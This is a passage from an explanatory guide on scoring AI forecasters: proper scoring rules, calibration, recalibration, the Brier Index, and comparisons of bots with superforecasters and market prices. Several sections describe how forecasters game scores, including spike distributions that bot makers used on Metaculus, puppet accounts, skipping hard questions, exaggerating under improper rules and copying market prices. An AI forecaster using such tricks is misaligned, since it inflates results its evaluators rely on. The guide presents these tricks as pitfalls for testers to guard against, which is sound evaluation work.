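Both formulas rank A first and B last, but the log score penalizes C's overconfidence more heavily. C's lead over B is three quarters the size of A's under the Brier score, but just over a quarter under the log score, because each of C's two mistakes has a log score of −3.0, compared with −1.6 for each of A's. If C had said 100% and 0% instead, its Brier score would have been 0.20, still better than B's, but its log score would have been minus infinity.

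The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950) worried in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters were "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. For a rain forecast, the original formula takes the difference between the forecast probability of rain and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it didn't) and squares it, then does the same for no rain and adds the two results. Scores therefore range from 0 to 2 and, for yes-or-no questions, are twice those from the version most people use now.

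It helps to check which formula a paper uses, because some differ by more than a factor of two. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) reports a modified Brier score that compares a model's confidence with a figure derived from the Metaculus crowd's final forecast. That figure cannot exceed 0.73, so a model that was certain and right would score at least 0.07 rather than 0.

### Why honest forecasts score best

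Gneiting and Raftery (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, 2005; journal version 2007) call a scoring rule proper if no forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than what it believes. The rule is strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. It expects a score of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

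p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reported probability q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Any other report makes the expected score worse, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster that believes 80% but reports 95% expects its score to be worse by 0.15² = 0.0225. The scores of A and C differ by exactly this amount because the deliveries were late as often as A forecast.

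For the log score, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q))

The expected score rises as q increases toward p and falls as q increases past p, so it is highest at q = p.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the favoured outcome happened, is proper but not strictly proper. No false report has a higher expected accuracy than the true belief, but many have the same one. A forecaster that believes 70% can report 51%, 70% or 99% and expect 70% accuracy each time, which is why A and C tie. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, notes that probabilities are typically more useful than yes-or-no predictions, and accuracy discards everything about them except which side of 50% they fall on. Paleka and colleagues found that several papers on AI forecasters report accuracy, and recommend using it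 only as a sanity check.

Some natural scoring formulas reward exaggeration. One is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the expected gap is p + q(1 − 2p) for a forecaster who believes p and reports q. For a belief of 70% this is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the report is 100%. On the ten deliveries, C would score better than A, with an average gap of 0.23 against 0.32. A system that gave forecasts of 100% and 0% would do better still, with 0.20.

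There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities is one of the primary texts on them, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general result from McCarthy in 1956 to Gneiting and Raftery. The result is easiest to see on a graph with the forecaster's belief p on the horizontal axis and its expected score on the vertical axis, where higher is better. Each possible report q gives a straight line, because the expected score is a weighted average of the scores q would get if the event happens and if it doesn't. The expected scores of honest reports, where q equals p, form a curve. The rule is strictly proper if that curve bends upwards everywhere and each report's line touches it only where p equals q. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, the curve is −p(1 − p), and the gap between it and the line for q is (q −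 p)².

Proper rules differ in how much weight they give to different decisions. The manufacturer should switch suppliers if the chance of bankruptcy is above 20%, but another firm's threshold might be 2% or 60%. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's result that a proper score is in effect a weighted total of the losses a forecast would cause at every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1 / (t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. The log score therefore suits people whose decisions depend on small probabilities, such as insurers.

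### Forecasts of numbers and ranges

The manufacturer may also want to know how many days late a delivery will be. A forecaster can answer with a probability for every possible delay. The usual score for such an answer is the continuous ranked probability score. It treats the forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each threshold y ("Will the delay be at most y days?"), and adds up their Brier scores:

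CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

Here F(y) is the forecast probability of a delay of at most y days, x is the actual delay, and the term 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if the delay was at most y days and 0 otherwise. Lower is better in this form. An equivalent formula is often easier to compute:

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the actual delay, and the second corrects for the forecast's spread.

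Suppose one system gives equal probability to delivery delays of 3 and 5 days, and another to delays of 0 and 8 days. The delivery is 4 days late. Both systems gave this delay no probability, so their log scores would both be minus infinity. The continuous ranked probability score is 1 − ½ = 0.5 days for the first system and 4 − 2 = 2 days for the second. When a forecast is a single number, this score is the size of the error, so a forecast of 6 days would also score 2 days. Testers can therefore use it to compare forecasts that include probabilities with forecasts that don't.

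Many people prefer to give a range, such as "90% sure that the delay will be between 2 and 8 days". If testers only check how often the ranges contain the answer, a forecaster can do well by giving very wide ranges most of the time. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that counts width as well as coverage. For a 90% range, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside the range, and lower scores are better. With a range of 2 to 8 days and a delay of 9 days, the score is 6 + 20 = 26. A range of 0 to 20 days would have scored 20, which is better here but worse whenever the narrower range contains the answer.

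People use improper formulas here too. For example, statisticians have chosen between models using a score that adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to its stated variance. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster can always improve theirs by claiming no uncertainty.

### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score combines two skills, and a tester can separate them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Murphy published the usual way to split the score in 1973. Put all N forecasts with the same stated probability into a group. In group k, let f be the stated probability, n the number of forecasts and o the share of events that happened, and let ō be the share that happened across all the groups. Then

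Brier score = Σ (n/N)(f − o)² − Σ (n/N)(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The score's three parts are calibration error, discrimination and base-rate uncertainty. Discrimination is subtracted because more of it lowers the score. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the events, and equals the score a forecaster would get by using the overall frequency as the probability for every event.

Half of the ten deliveries were late, so the base-rate uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A and C both sorted the deliveries into one group where 80% were late and another where 20% were. Both rates differ from the overall rate by 0.3, so A and C each have a discrimination of 0.3² = 0.09. A's stated probabilities match these frequencies, while C's are off by 0.15 in both groups.

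| System | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825 |

C's forecasts distinguish late deliveries from on-time ones as well as A's do, and their only fault is that the percentages are miscalibrated. B's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but give no information about which deliveries will be late.

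Merkle and Hartman (2018) warn in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that such splits generally work only for repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. Most AI benchmarks, however, mix questions about wars, share prices and sports results. Suppose half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that gives 50% for every coin flip and 5% for every rare event can't tell one coin flip from another, or one rare event from another. It still gets about 0.05 for discrimination, over half as much as A, only because it recognises which kind of question it faces.

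### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, as forecaster A's do at (20%, 20%) and (80%, 80%). Forecaster C's points are at (5%, 20%) and (95%, 80%). The line joining them is flatter than the diagonal, which usually indicates overconfidence. A steeper line indicates that the forecaster stays too close to 50%.

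Brier drew up a table of this kind for 85 rain forecasts. It rained after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust the scale. Brier also pointed out that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't show that the forecasts are useful. Their usefulness depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%, which B never does.

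Researchers often condense the diagram into a single number, the expected calibration error. This is the average distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. It is 0 for A and B and 0.15 for C. But real forecasters use many probabilities, so the tester has to group similar ones into bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. C's ten forecasts average 50%, and half the deliveries were late, so if the tester puts all ten into one bin, C's calibration error is 0.

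Bins that are too narrow cause the opposite problem. Suppose each system's forecasts had varied slightly, with A giving 79%, 80% and 81%, and the tester put each forecast in its own bin. The observed frequency in every bin would then be 0% or 100%. A's calibration error would be about 0.32 and C's about 0.23, so C would look better calibrated despite being overconfident. With one forecast per bin, the measure is just the average unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, which forecasters can reduce by exaggerating.

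Small samples can also make good forecasters look bad. If five events each have an 80% chance, exactly four will happen only 41% of the time, so A was somewhat lucky to land on the diagonal. In a bin of ten such events, the observed frequency will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, and in a bin of a hundred by about 3. The evidence against C is also weak, because a forecaster whose 95% and 5% probabilities were exactly right would still be wrong on at least two of ten independent deliveries about 9% of the time. A reliability diagram should therefore show how many forecasts each point represents.

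### How each measure can mislead

Even with good bins, a less informative forecaster can look better calibrated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a question about whether each one will become pope. A forecaster that gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one of the 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% of them, and the forecast was 10%.

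The better forecaster could not have been perfectly calibrated whatever the outcome, because the share of front-runners who win can only be 0% or 20%. Both proper scores still rank it above the forecaster that gave everyone a 1% chance. Its mean Brier score is about 0.0085, against 0.0099, and its mean log score is −0.032, against −0.056. Calibration is useful for finding what is wrong with a forecaster, but not for ranking forecasters.

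Average Brier scores mislead in a different way, because questions about events with a chance near 50% dominate them. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that always gives these base rates has an expected score of 0.25 on the first kind and 0.0475 on the second. If it answered every 5% question perfectly but did no better on the others, its average would be 0.125. If it instead improved from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions and did no better on the others, its average would be about 0.10. A benchmark would rank the second improvement higher, even if the 5% questions were about wars and the 50% questions were about football matches.

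The proof above helps explain this, because the expected loss from a wrong probability is (q − p)². Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% therefore brings the same expected penalty as saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%. The log score penalizes the mistake about the rare event nearly ninety times as much as the other mistake. A simple remedy is to report common and rare events separately. The problem also makes average scores from different sets of questions impossible to compare directly. A score of 0.10 would be excellent on coin flips and terrible on events with a 5% chance.

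The log score is better than the Brier score for rare events but much more sensitive to wrong resolutions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to an event that does not happen, and the resolver mistakenly records that it did. The log score falls from nearly 0 to −6.9. On a test of 100 questions, this one error lowers the average log score by 0.069, half the gap between A and C. The same error worsens the average Brier score by 0.01.

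A forecaster that expects such errors should hedge. Paleka and colleagues work out by how much in a simple model where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fraction η of the answers is wrong. Compared with an honest forecaster, one that never goes below t or above 1 − t gets the largest gain at

t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

With 5% of answers wrong, t is about 9%, so this forecaster should say 9% even about events it considers impossible. The average gain is small, about 0.005. The incentive exists under the Brier score too, because forecasts are scored against the recorded answer. If 5% of answers are wrong, an impossible event has a 5% chance of being recorded as a yes, and 5% is the best report under either score. Saying 0% instead of 5% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025 and the expected log score by an infinite amount.

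Forecasters can also exploit the log score on numeric questions. One FutureEval question was about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, and Metaculus had originally set it up to allow any number between 0 and 150, including fractions. The score depended on the forecast's probability density at the answer. Some bot makers put all their probability into narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". If each spike is a tenth of a unit wide, the density there is ten times as high as it would be if the same probability were spread evenly over the whole unit, and the log score rises by ln 10, or 2.3. Raising the probability of the right answer from 10% to 100% on a yes-or-no question would add the same amount.

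A forecaster can honestly put spikes at whole numbers, since Airbus can't deliver half an aircraft, but doing so shows no skill at forecasting deliveries. The spikes also gave bots an unfair advantage, because people would have had to draw them by hand on a screen. Metaculus converted such questions to a fixed list of possible answers. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same trick in a 2005 machine-learning contest. They recommend using either a fixed list of answers or a score based on cumulative probabilities, such as the continuous ranked probability score.

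Under a strictly proper score, honest forecasts get the best score on average, but a contestant who wants to come first may do better by gambling. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a long series of flips of a coin with an unknown bias, which is equally likely to be two thirds or one third towards heads. An honest forecaster says 50% and gets a log score of −0.69 per flip in either case. A forecaster that always says two thirds gets −0.64 if it guessed the bias correctly and −0.87 if not, for a worse average of −0.75. But if one rival always says two thirds and another always says one third, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. In a real tournament, a national election can have the same effect as the coin's unknown bias because it affects the answers to many questions. Testing forecasters over several separate periods makes such gambles less likely to succeed.

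### Correcting forecasts after the fact

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Once a tester knows that C exaggerates, a formula can pull its forecasts back towards 50%. A common one is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form replaces a forecast p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a. Values of a above 1 push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and values below 1 pull them towards 50%. With a = 0.47, C's 95% becomes 80% and its 5% becomes 20%. C's Brier score then falls from 0.1825 to 0.16, the same as A's. No value of a can improve B's score, because a forecast of 50% stays at 50%.

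Language models often have the opposite fault from C. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and reports that the models hedge too much. In one example, OpenAI's o3 was asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It cited the record's 14-year survival as evidence of a chance of over 99% for any given week, then lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings causes this caution. Changing the instructions to the model did little to reduce it.

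Their system has ten AI agents research each question separately and give a probability. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among them, searches further to resolve them, and replaces the average forecast only if it is highly confident in its correction. Platt scaling then makes the result more extreme by multiplying its log odds by a fixed factor of √3 (about 1.73). This turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 97% into 99.8%.

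The system was tested on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark that Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024. A plain average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. The supervisor alone lowered the score to 0.1125, and the full system scored 0.1076, so the scaling probably accounts for about 0.005 of the improvement. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.1110. The system's lead over them was not statistically significant.

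These results came from a backtest, so leaks of later information could have made them look too good. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of the search results contained such leaks. In a version without the supervisor or the scaling, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five suspicious results, and the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price lacked.

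The scaling factor matters less than whether new questions resemble the old ones. Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting the factor to their own test. When they fitted it on a different set of forecasting questions, the score was 0.1104, better than no correction but worse than the fixed factor. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising curve of any shape, did worse at 0.1134. They compared the methods on the benchmark, which may slightly overstate the performance of the one they chose.

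Making a forecast more extreme also risks a worse score. Turning 60% into 67% lowers the Brier score by 0.05 if the event happens and raises it by 0.09 if it doesn't. This improves the average score only if events that the system gives 60% happen more than about 63% of the time. The same scaling would turn A's 80% forecasts into 92% and worsen its Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.174.

A fair comparison between the AI system and superforecasters should correct both for excess caution. Superforecasters' median forecasts also improved when Alur and colleagues made them more extreme, and the best factor was 1.72, almost the same as the one the AI system used. The system still scored better than the corrected superforecasters, but the similar factors suggest that some of the excess caution comes from combining many forecasts rather than from anything peculiar to language models.

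### The Brier Index

Few people have a feel for what a Brier score of 0.16 means. By March 2026, the organisers of ForecastBench had adopted the Brier Index as their main measure:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On this index, a perfect forecaster scores 100%, one that always says 50% scores 50%, and one that is always certain and wrong scores 0%. A's index is 60%, C's is 57.3% and B's is 50%. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index, superforecasters led the ForecastBench leaderboard with 70.6%, and the best AI systems had 67.9%.

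A's index of 60% means that it did as well as a forecaster that gave exactly 60% to the correct answer every time. This is different from getting 60% of the questions right. A forecaster that says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of every question, but its index is only 51%. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the ForecastBench results, describes 50% as the level of an uninformed guess, but a forecaster can beat that just by leaning towards No. In FutureEval's spring round, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, and saying 33% every time would have given an index of 53% on those questions.

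Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Two readers pointed out that this does not follow, and the post now carries a correction. On a single question, the index is 1 minus the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely should report 100% to maximise its expected score. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added. With ten independent questions, the best report is very close to the forecaster's true belief, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. Its organisers also average the Brier scores before converting them, which keeps the ranking the same as under the Brier score. Converting each question's score before averaging would rank forecasters by the unsquared gap instead.

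A skill score gives the improvement over a baseline as a share of the greatest possible improvement. With B as the baseline, A's skill score is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 36% and C's is 27%. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper too, but Murphy showed that for the Brier version, the benefit of a dishonest report becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Changing the scale can also change predictions about AI progress. Kučinskas and colleagues drew a straight line through the best AI scores over time to estimate when AI would match the superforecasters. For the same forecasts, the estimate was March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the index.

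### Choosing a score

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, because each has different weaknesses. The main measure should depend on what the tester wants to know. The next section covers relative scores, such as the peer score that Metaculus uses to compare forecasters on the same questions.

| Purpose | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
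| Rank forecasters on ordinary yes-or-no questions | Brier score | Use the same questions for everyone and report rare events separately |
| Judge forecasts of rare events | Log score | Check the resolutions by hand, especially where a confident forecast seems wrong |
| Judge forecasts of quantities or dates | Continuous ranked probability score | Report different units separately, since days and dollars do not average |
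| Judge ranges | Interval score | Have every forecaster use the same level, such as 90% |
| Decide whether to take the percentages at face value | Reliability diagram | Show the number of forecasts at each point and try several sets of bins |
| Find out whether recalibration could help | Calibration error and discrimination | Fit the correction on one set of questions and test it on another |
| Explain results to the public | Brier Index | Average the Brier scores first and say that it is not the percentage correct |

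If the Brier and log scores rank two forecasters differently, the cause is often a few very confident forecasts that seem to have been wrong. The tester should check each of those questions. Some may have been resolved incorrectly, and correcting them may remove the disagreement. If the resolutions are right, the choice of score depends on the user. The manufacturer may tolerate an occasional overconfident forecast about a late delivery, but an insurer that treats a 1% risk as a 0.01% risk could go bankrupt.

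## Comparing an AI forecaster with people and markets

A forecaster's score means little without another forecaster's score to compare it with, whichever scoring method a tester picks. Suppose a supplier delivers late 5% of the time. A clerk who wrote "5%" beside every order without reading it would have a Brier score of 0.0475. A system that scored 0.06 on the same orders did worse than the clerk, even though its score looks far better than System A's 0.16. The clerk's rule is a baseline, meaning any forecaster or simple rule that a tester uses for comparison.

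Most of the argument in 2026 is about how AI forecasters compare with market prices and the best human forecasters, which are much stronger baselines. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI forecasters as equal to or better than the top humans on traditional forecasting questions. There is fairly good evidence that the best AI systems equal the top humans on questions that resolve within months, but not yet that AI forecasters are better.

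### Head-to-head and peer scores

Metaculus compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(a / b)

where a is the probability that the first forecaster gave to what happened and b is the probability that the second one gave. Suppose an AI system gives an 80% chance that a delivery will be late and the purchasing manager gives 70%. If the delivery is late, the system scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.7) = 13.4. If it is on time, the system scores 100 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −40.5. The formula is 100 times the difference between the two log scores. Nothing the system reports can change the manager's half of it, so honest forecasts remain the best policy on average.

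Hard questions lower both forecasters' scores, and the ratio removes most of that shared effect. If one forecaster gave 5% and the other 4% to an event that then happened, both get very poor log scores, but the first still scores 22 points higher than the second.

A peer score averages a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else who answered. If three forecasters gave 80%, 70% and 60% to something that happened, their peer scores are 21.1, 1.0 and −22.1. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so a forecaster's peer score depends on how well the others did. The combined forecast of Metaculus users averages 14.8 against those users, and the bot that won the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament averaged 18.9 against other bots. The bot's higher average doesn't show that it was the better forecaster, because it faced different opponents.

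A forecaster could even improve its peer score by adding bad opponents. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes someone who opens many puppet accounts and has them forecast badly on the questions the main account has answered. This tactic would not affect a head-to-head score against a fixed opponent.

### When forecasters answer different questions

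Forecasters are harder to compare when they answered different questions, because a plain average rewards those who avoid the difficult ones. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should, to protect that average, skip every question whose true probability is between p and 1 − p, even if it knows that probability exactly. System A's score of 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, so A would protect its average by skipping every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%.

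FutureEval ranks by total peer score, which removes the reward for skipping questions. ForecastBench has to compare AI systems and superforecasters that answered questions from different years, so it adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains this adjustment.

Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and their difficulty is measured by the Brier score of the market price. The other half come from databases and have no price, so the method treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's difficulty and luck, and estimates skill and difficulty together from the scores of everyone who answered.

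Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.04 on questions from 2024, and a new model beats the old one by 0.05 on questions from 2026. The method then puts the new model 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same questions. This works only if the old model is as good in 2026 as it was in 2024, but its knowledge becomes more outdated every month. ForecastBench therefore stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Comparing forecasters from distant years then requires more intermediate models, and each additional comparison adds some error.

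The adjustment still makes rankings much more accurate. In the organisers' simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

### FutureEval's matched comparison

FutureEval avoids the chain by asking people and bots the same questions in the same week. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring season. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on its site. They answered a random third of the bots' questions, of which 99 counted. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. For yes-or-no questions, each side's team forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

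Metaculus picked the ten members of the bot team by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer. If it had picked the ten bots that did best on the questions both groups answered, some would have made the team through luck on those questions, and the comparison would have overstated the team's skill.

The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score against the professionals in all six seasons. The last column expresses that score in terms of a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave an 80% probability to the actual outcome.

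| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73.2% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67.0% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 79.8% |

The summer result comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table follows from that p-value.

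The bots clearly improved between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. The gap shrank by 18.8 points, about four times the standard error of the change. The change from spring to summer is far too small to distinguish from noise.

"The bots" here means a team of the ten best bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the best ten had done two years earlier. Individual results also favoured people, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

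In the spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, which would happen only about one time in a hundred if the two teams were equally good. But they were usually only a little closer, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots made up the difference in the average on a few questions where the professionals' forecasts were much worse.

### How many questions it takes to confirm a small lead

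Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the teams are equally good. The spring confidence interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average. With 99 questions, this margin equals 1.98 × s / √99, where s is the standard deviation of the head-to-head score across questions, so s is about 18 points. The lead of 1.25 points is much smaller than the typical effect of luck on a single question.

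For the margin of error to shrink to 1.25 points, the number of questions n would have to satisfy

1.96 × 18.2 / √n = 1.25

which gives n ≈ 800. Even that would be a gamble. If the professionals' true lead were exactly 1.25 points, a test with 800 questions would find it significant only about half the time. An 80% chance of confirming it would take about 1,650 questions. FutureEval now runs about three seasons a year with roughly 100 shared questions each, so 800 questions would take almost three years and 1,650 over five. By then the bots would be different bots.

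With 99 questions, the spring season had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points, and it would have missed most smaller ones. The results rule out large gaps, since they fit anything from a professional lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of just over 2. That is close enough to treat the two teams as equal if 5 points is the smallest difference worth paying for, but not for someone who trades on differences of 1 point.

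The spread also changes over time. In Q2 2025 it was about 42 points per question, more than twice the figure for spring 2026, partly because the two teams disagreed more. As bots' and professionals' forecasts become more similar, the comparison on each question becomes less noisy, but the remaining gap also shrinks.

### The dispute over parity on ForecastBench

In the first ForecastBench paper, Karger and colleagues had people and models answer the same 200 questions, and the superforecasters clearly beat the best model (p < 0.001). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that several AI systems no longer differed significantly from the superforecasters, with p = 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from Google DeepMind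 and xAI. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed how ForecastBench calculates its market scores. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast once, on July 21, 2024. On the 57 market questions from that round that had resolved by August 2026, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, an edge of 0.0173. Cassi's system had an edge of 0.0220 on a different, later set of questions. ForecastBench subtracts each edge from 0.0769, the average difficulty of all its market questions, and converts the result to the Brier Index, giving 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi.

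That one-point lead could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354 and Cassi's runs from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The overall score weights the market and database averages equally, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 database questions.

Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because harder questions had entered the pool. Their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. A forecaster's edge over the market is safer to quote.

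Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, rejected the parity finding. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections deserve to be judged on their merits. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the benchmark compares constantly improving AI systems with forecasts collected once, in July 2024, from people who mostly worked alone. In an earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it said that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while the company normally uses at least 16, with structured ways of combining and challenging their views. It also pointed out that AI developers now know which databases the questions come from and can prepare for them.

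The age of the human forecasts is a weakness, but it is not obvious which side it favours. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, the same people would find it harder to beat those prices by 0.0173 today, so the comparison overrates the superforecasters. It underrates them if people now forecast better because they use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's work, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28%.

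The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is stronger, because teams of superforecasters usually beat individuals. But ForecastBench used the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures part of the benefit of a group. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark was unfair to AI because it compared one model with the median of a crowd. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

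Much of Good Judgment's argument does not apply to FutureEval, whose professionals forecast recently, saw one another's forecasts and had days to think. In July, Good Judgment cited these professionals' large leads over the bots, which fairly described the results then available. The spring results, published in September, showed that the lead had almost disappeared.

The institute acknowledged most of these problems. It warned that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

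### Copying the market price

Market prices are a hard baseline to beat. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The analysis found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. However, the more accurate prices are, the better a forecaster can do by copying them.

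ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets models use market prices in their forecasts. Each market question comes with the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the time, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The forecast and the price were identical on 26 of 122 questions.

Copying the crowd helps a forecaster on any platform that scores people relative to one another. Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 80%, and a third copies their average, 70%. If the event happens, the first two forecasters' Brier scores average 0.10 and the copier gets 0.09 (lower is better). If it doesn't, they average 0.50 and the copier gets 0.49. The copier beats their average either way, without knowing anything about the question. Sempere and Lawsen prove this in general. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus,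 thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median on every question.

Dominus measured how much ForecastBench entries improved on the market price they were shown. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price and would have scored better by copying it more closely. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. However, Dominus estimates that about two entries would reach significance by luck even if none of the 90 or so strongest were really better than the price.

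Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve the easier test because other people had named them before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for topping the leaderboard on largely the same data that the analysis used.

Two good forecasters will often agree, so a forecast close to the market price isn't proof of copying. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. A better test for copying is to withhold the price. ForecastBench ran its own simple models with and without the price, and their median score fell from 68.1 to 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would have got by always answering 50%.

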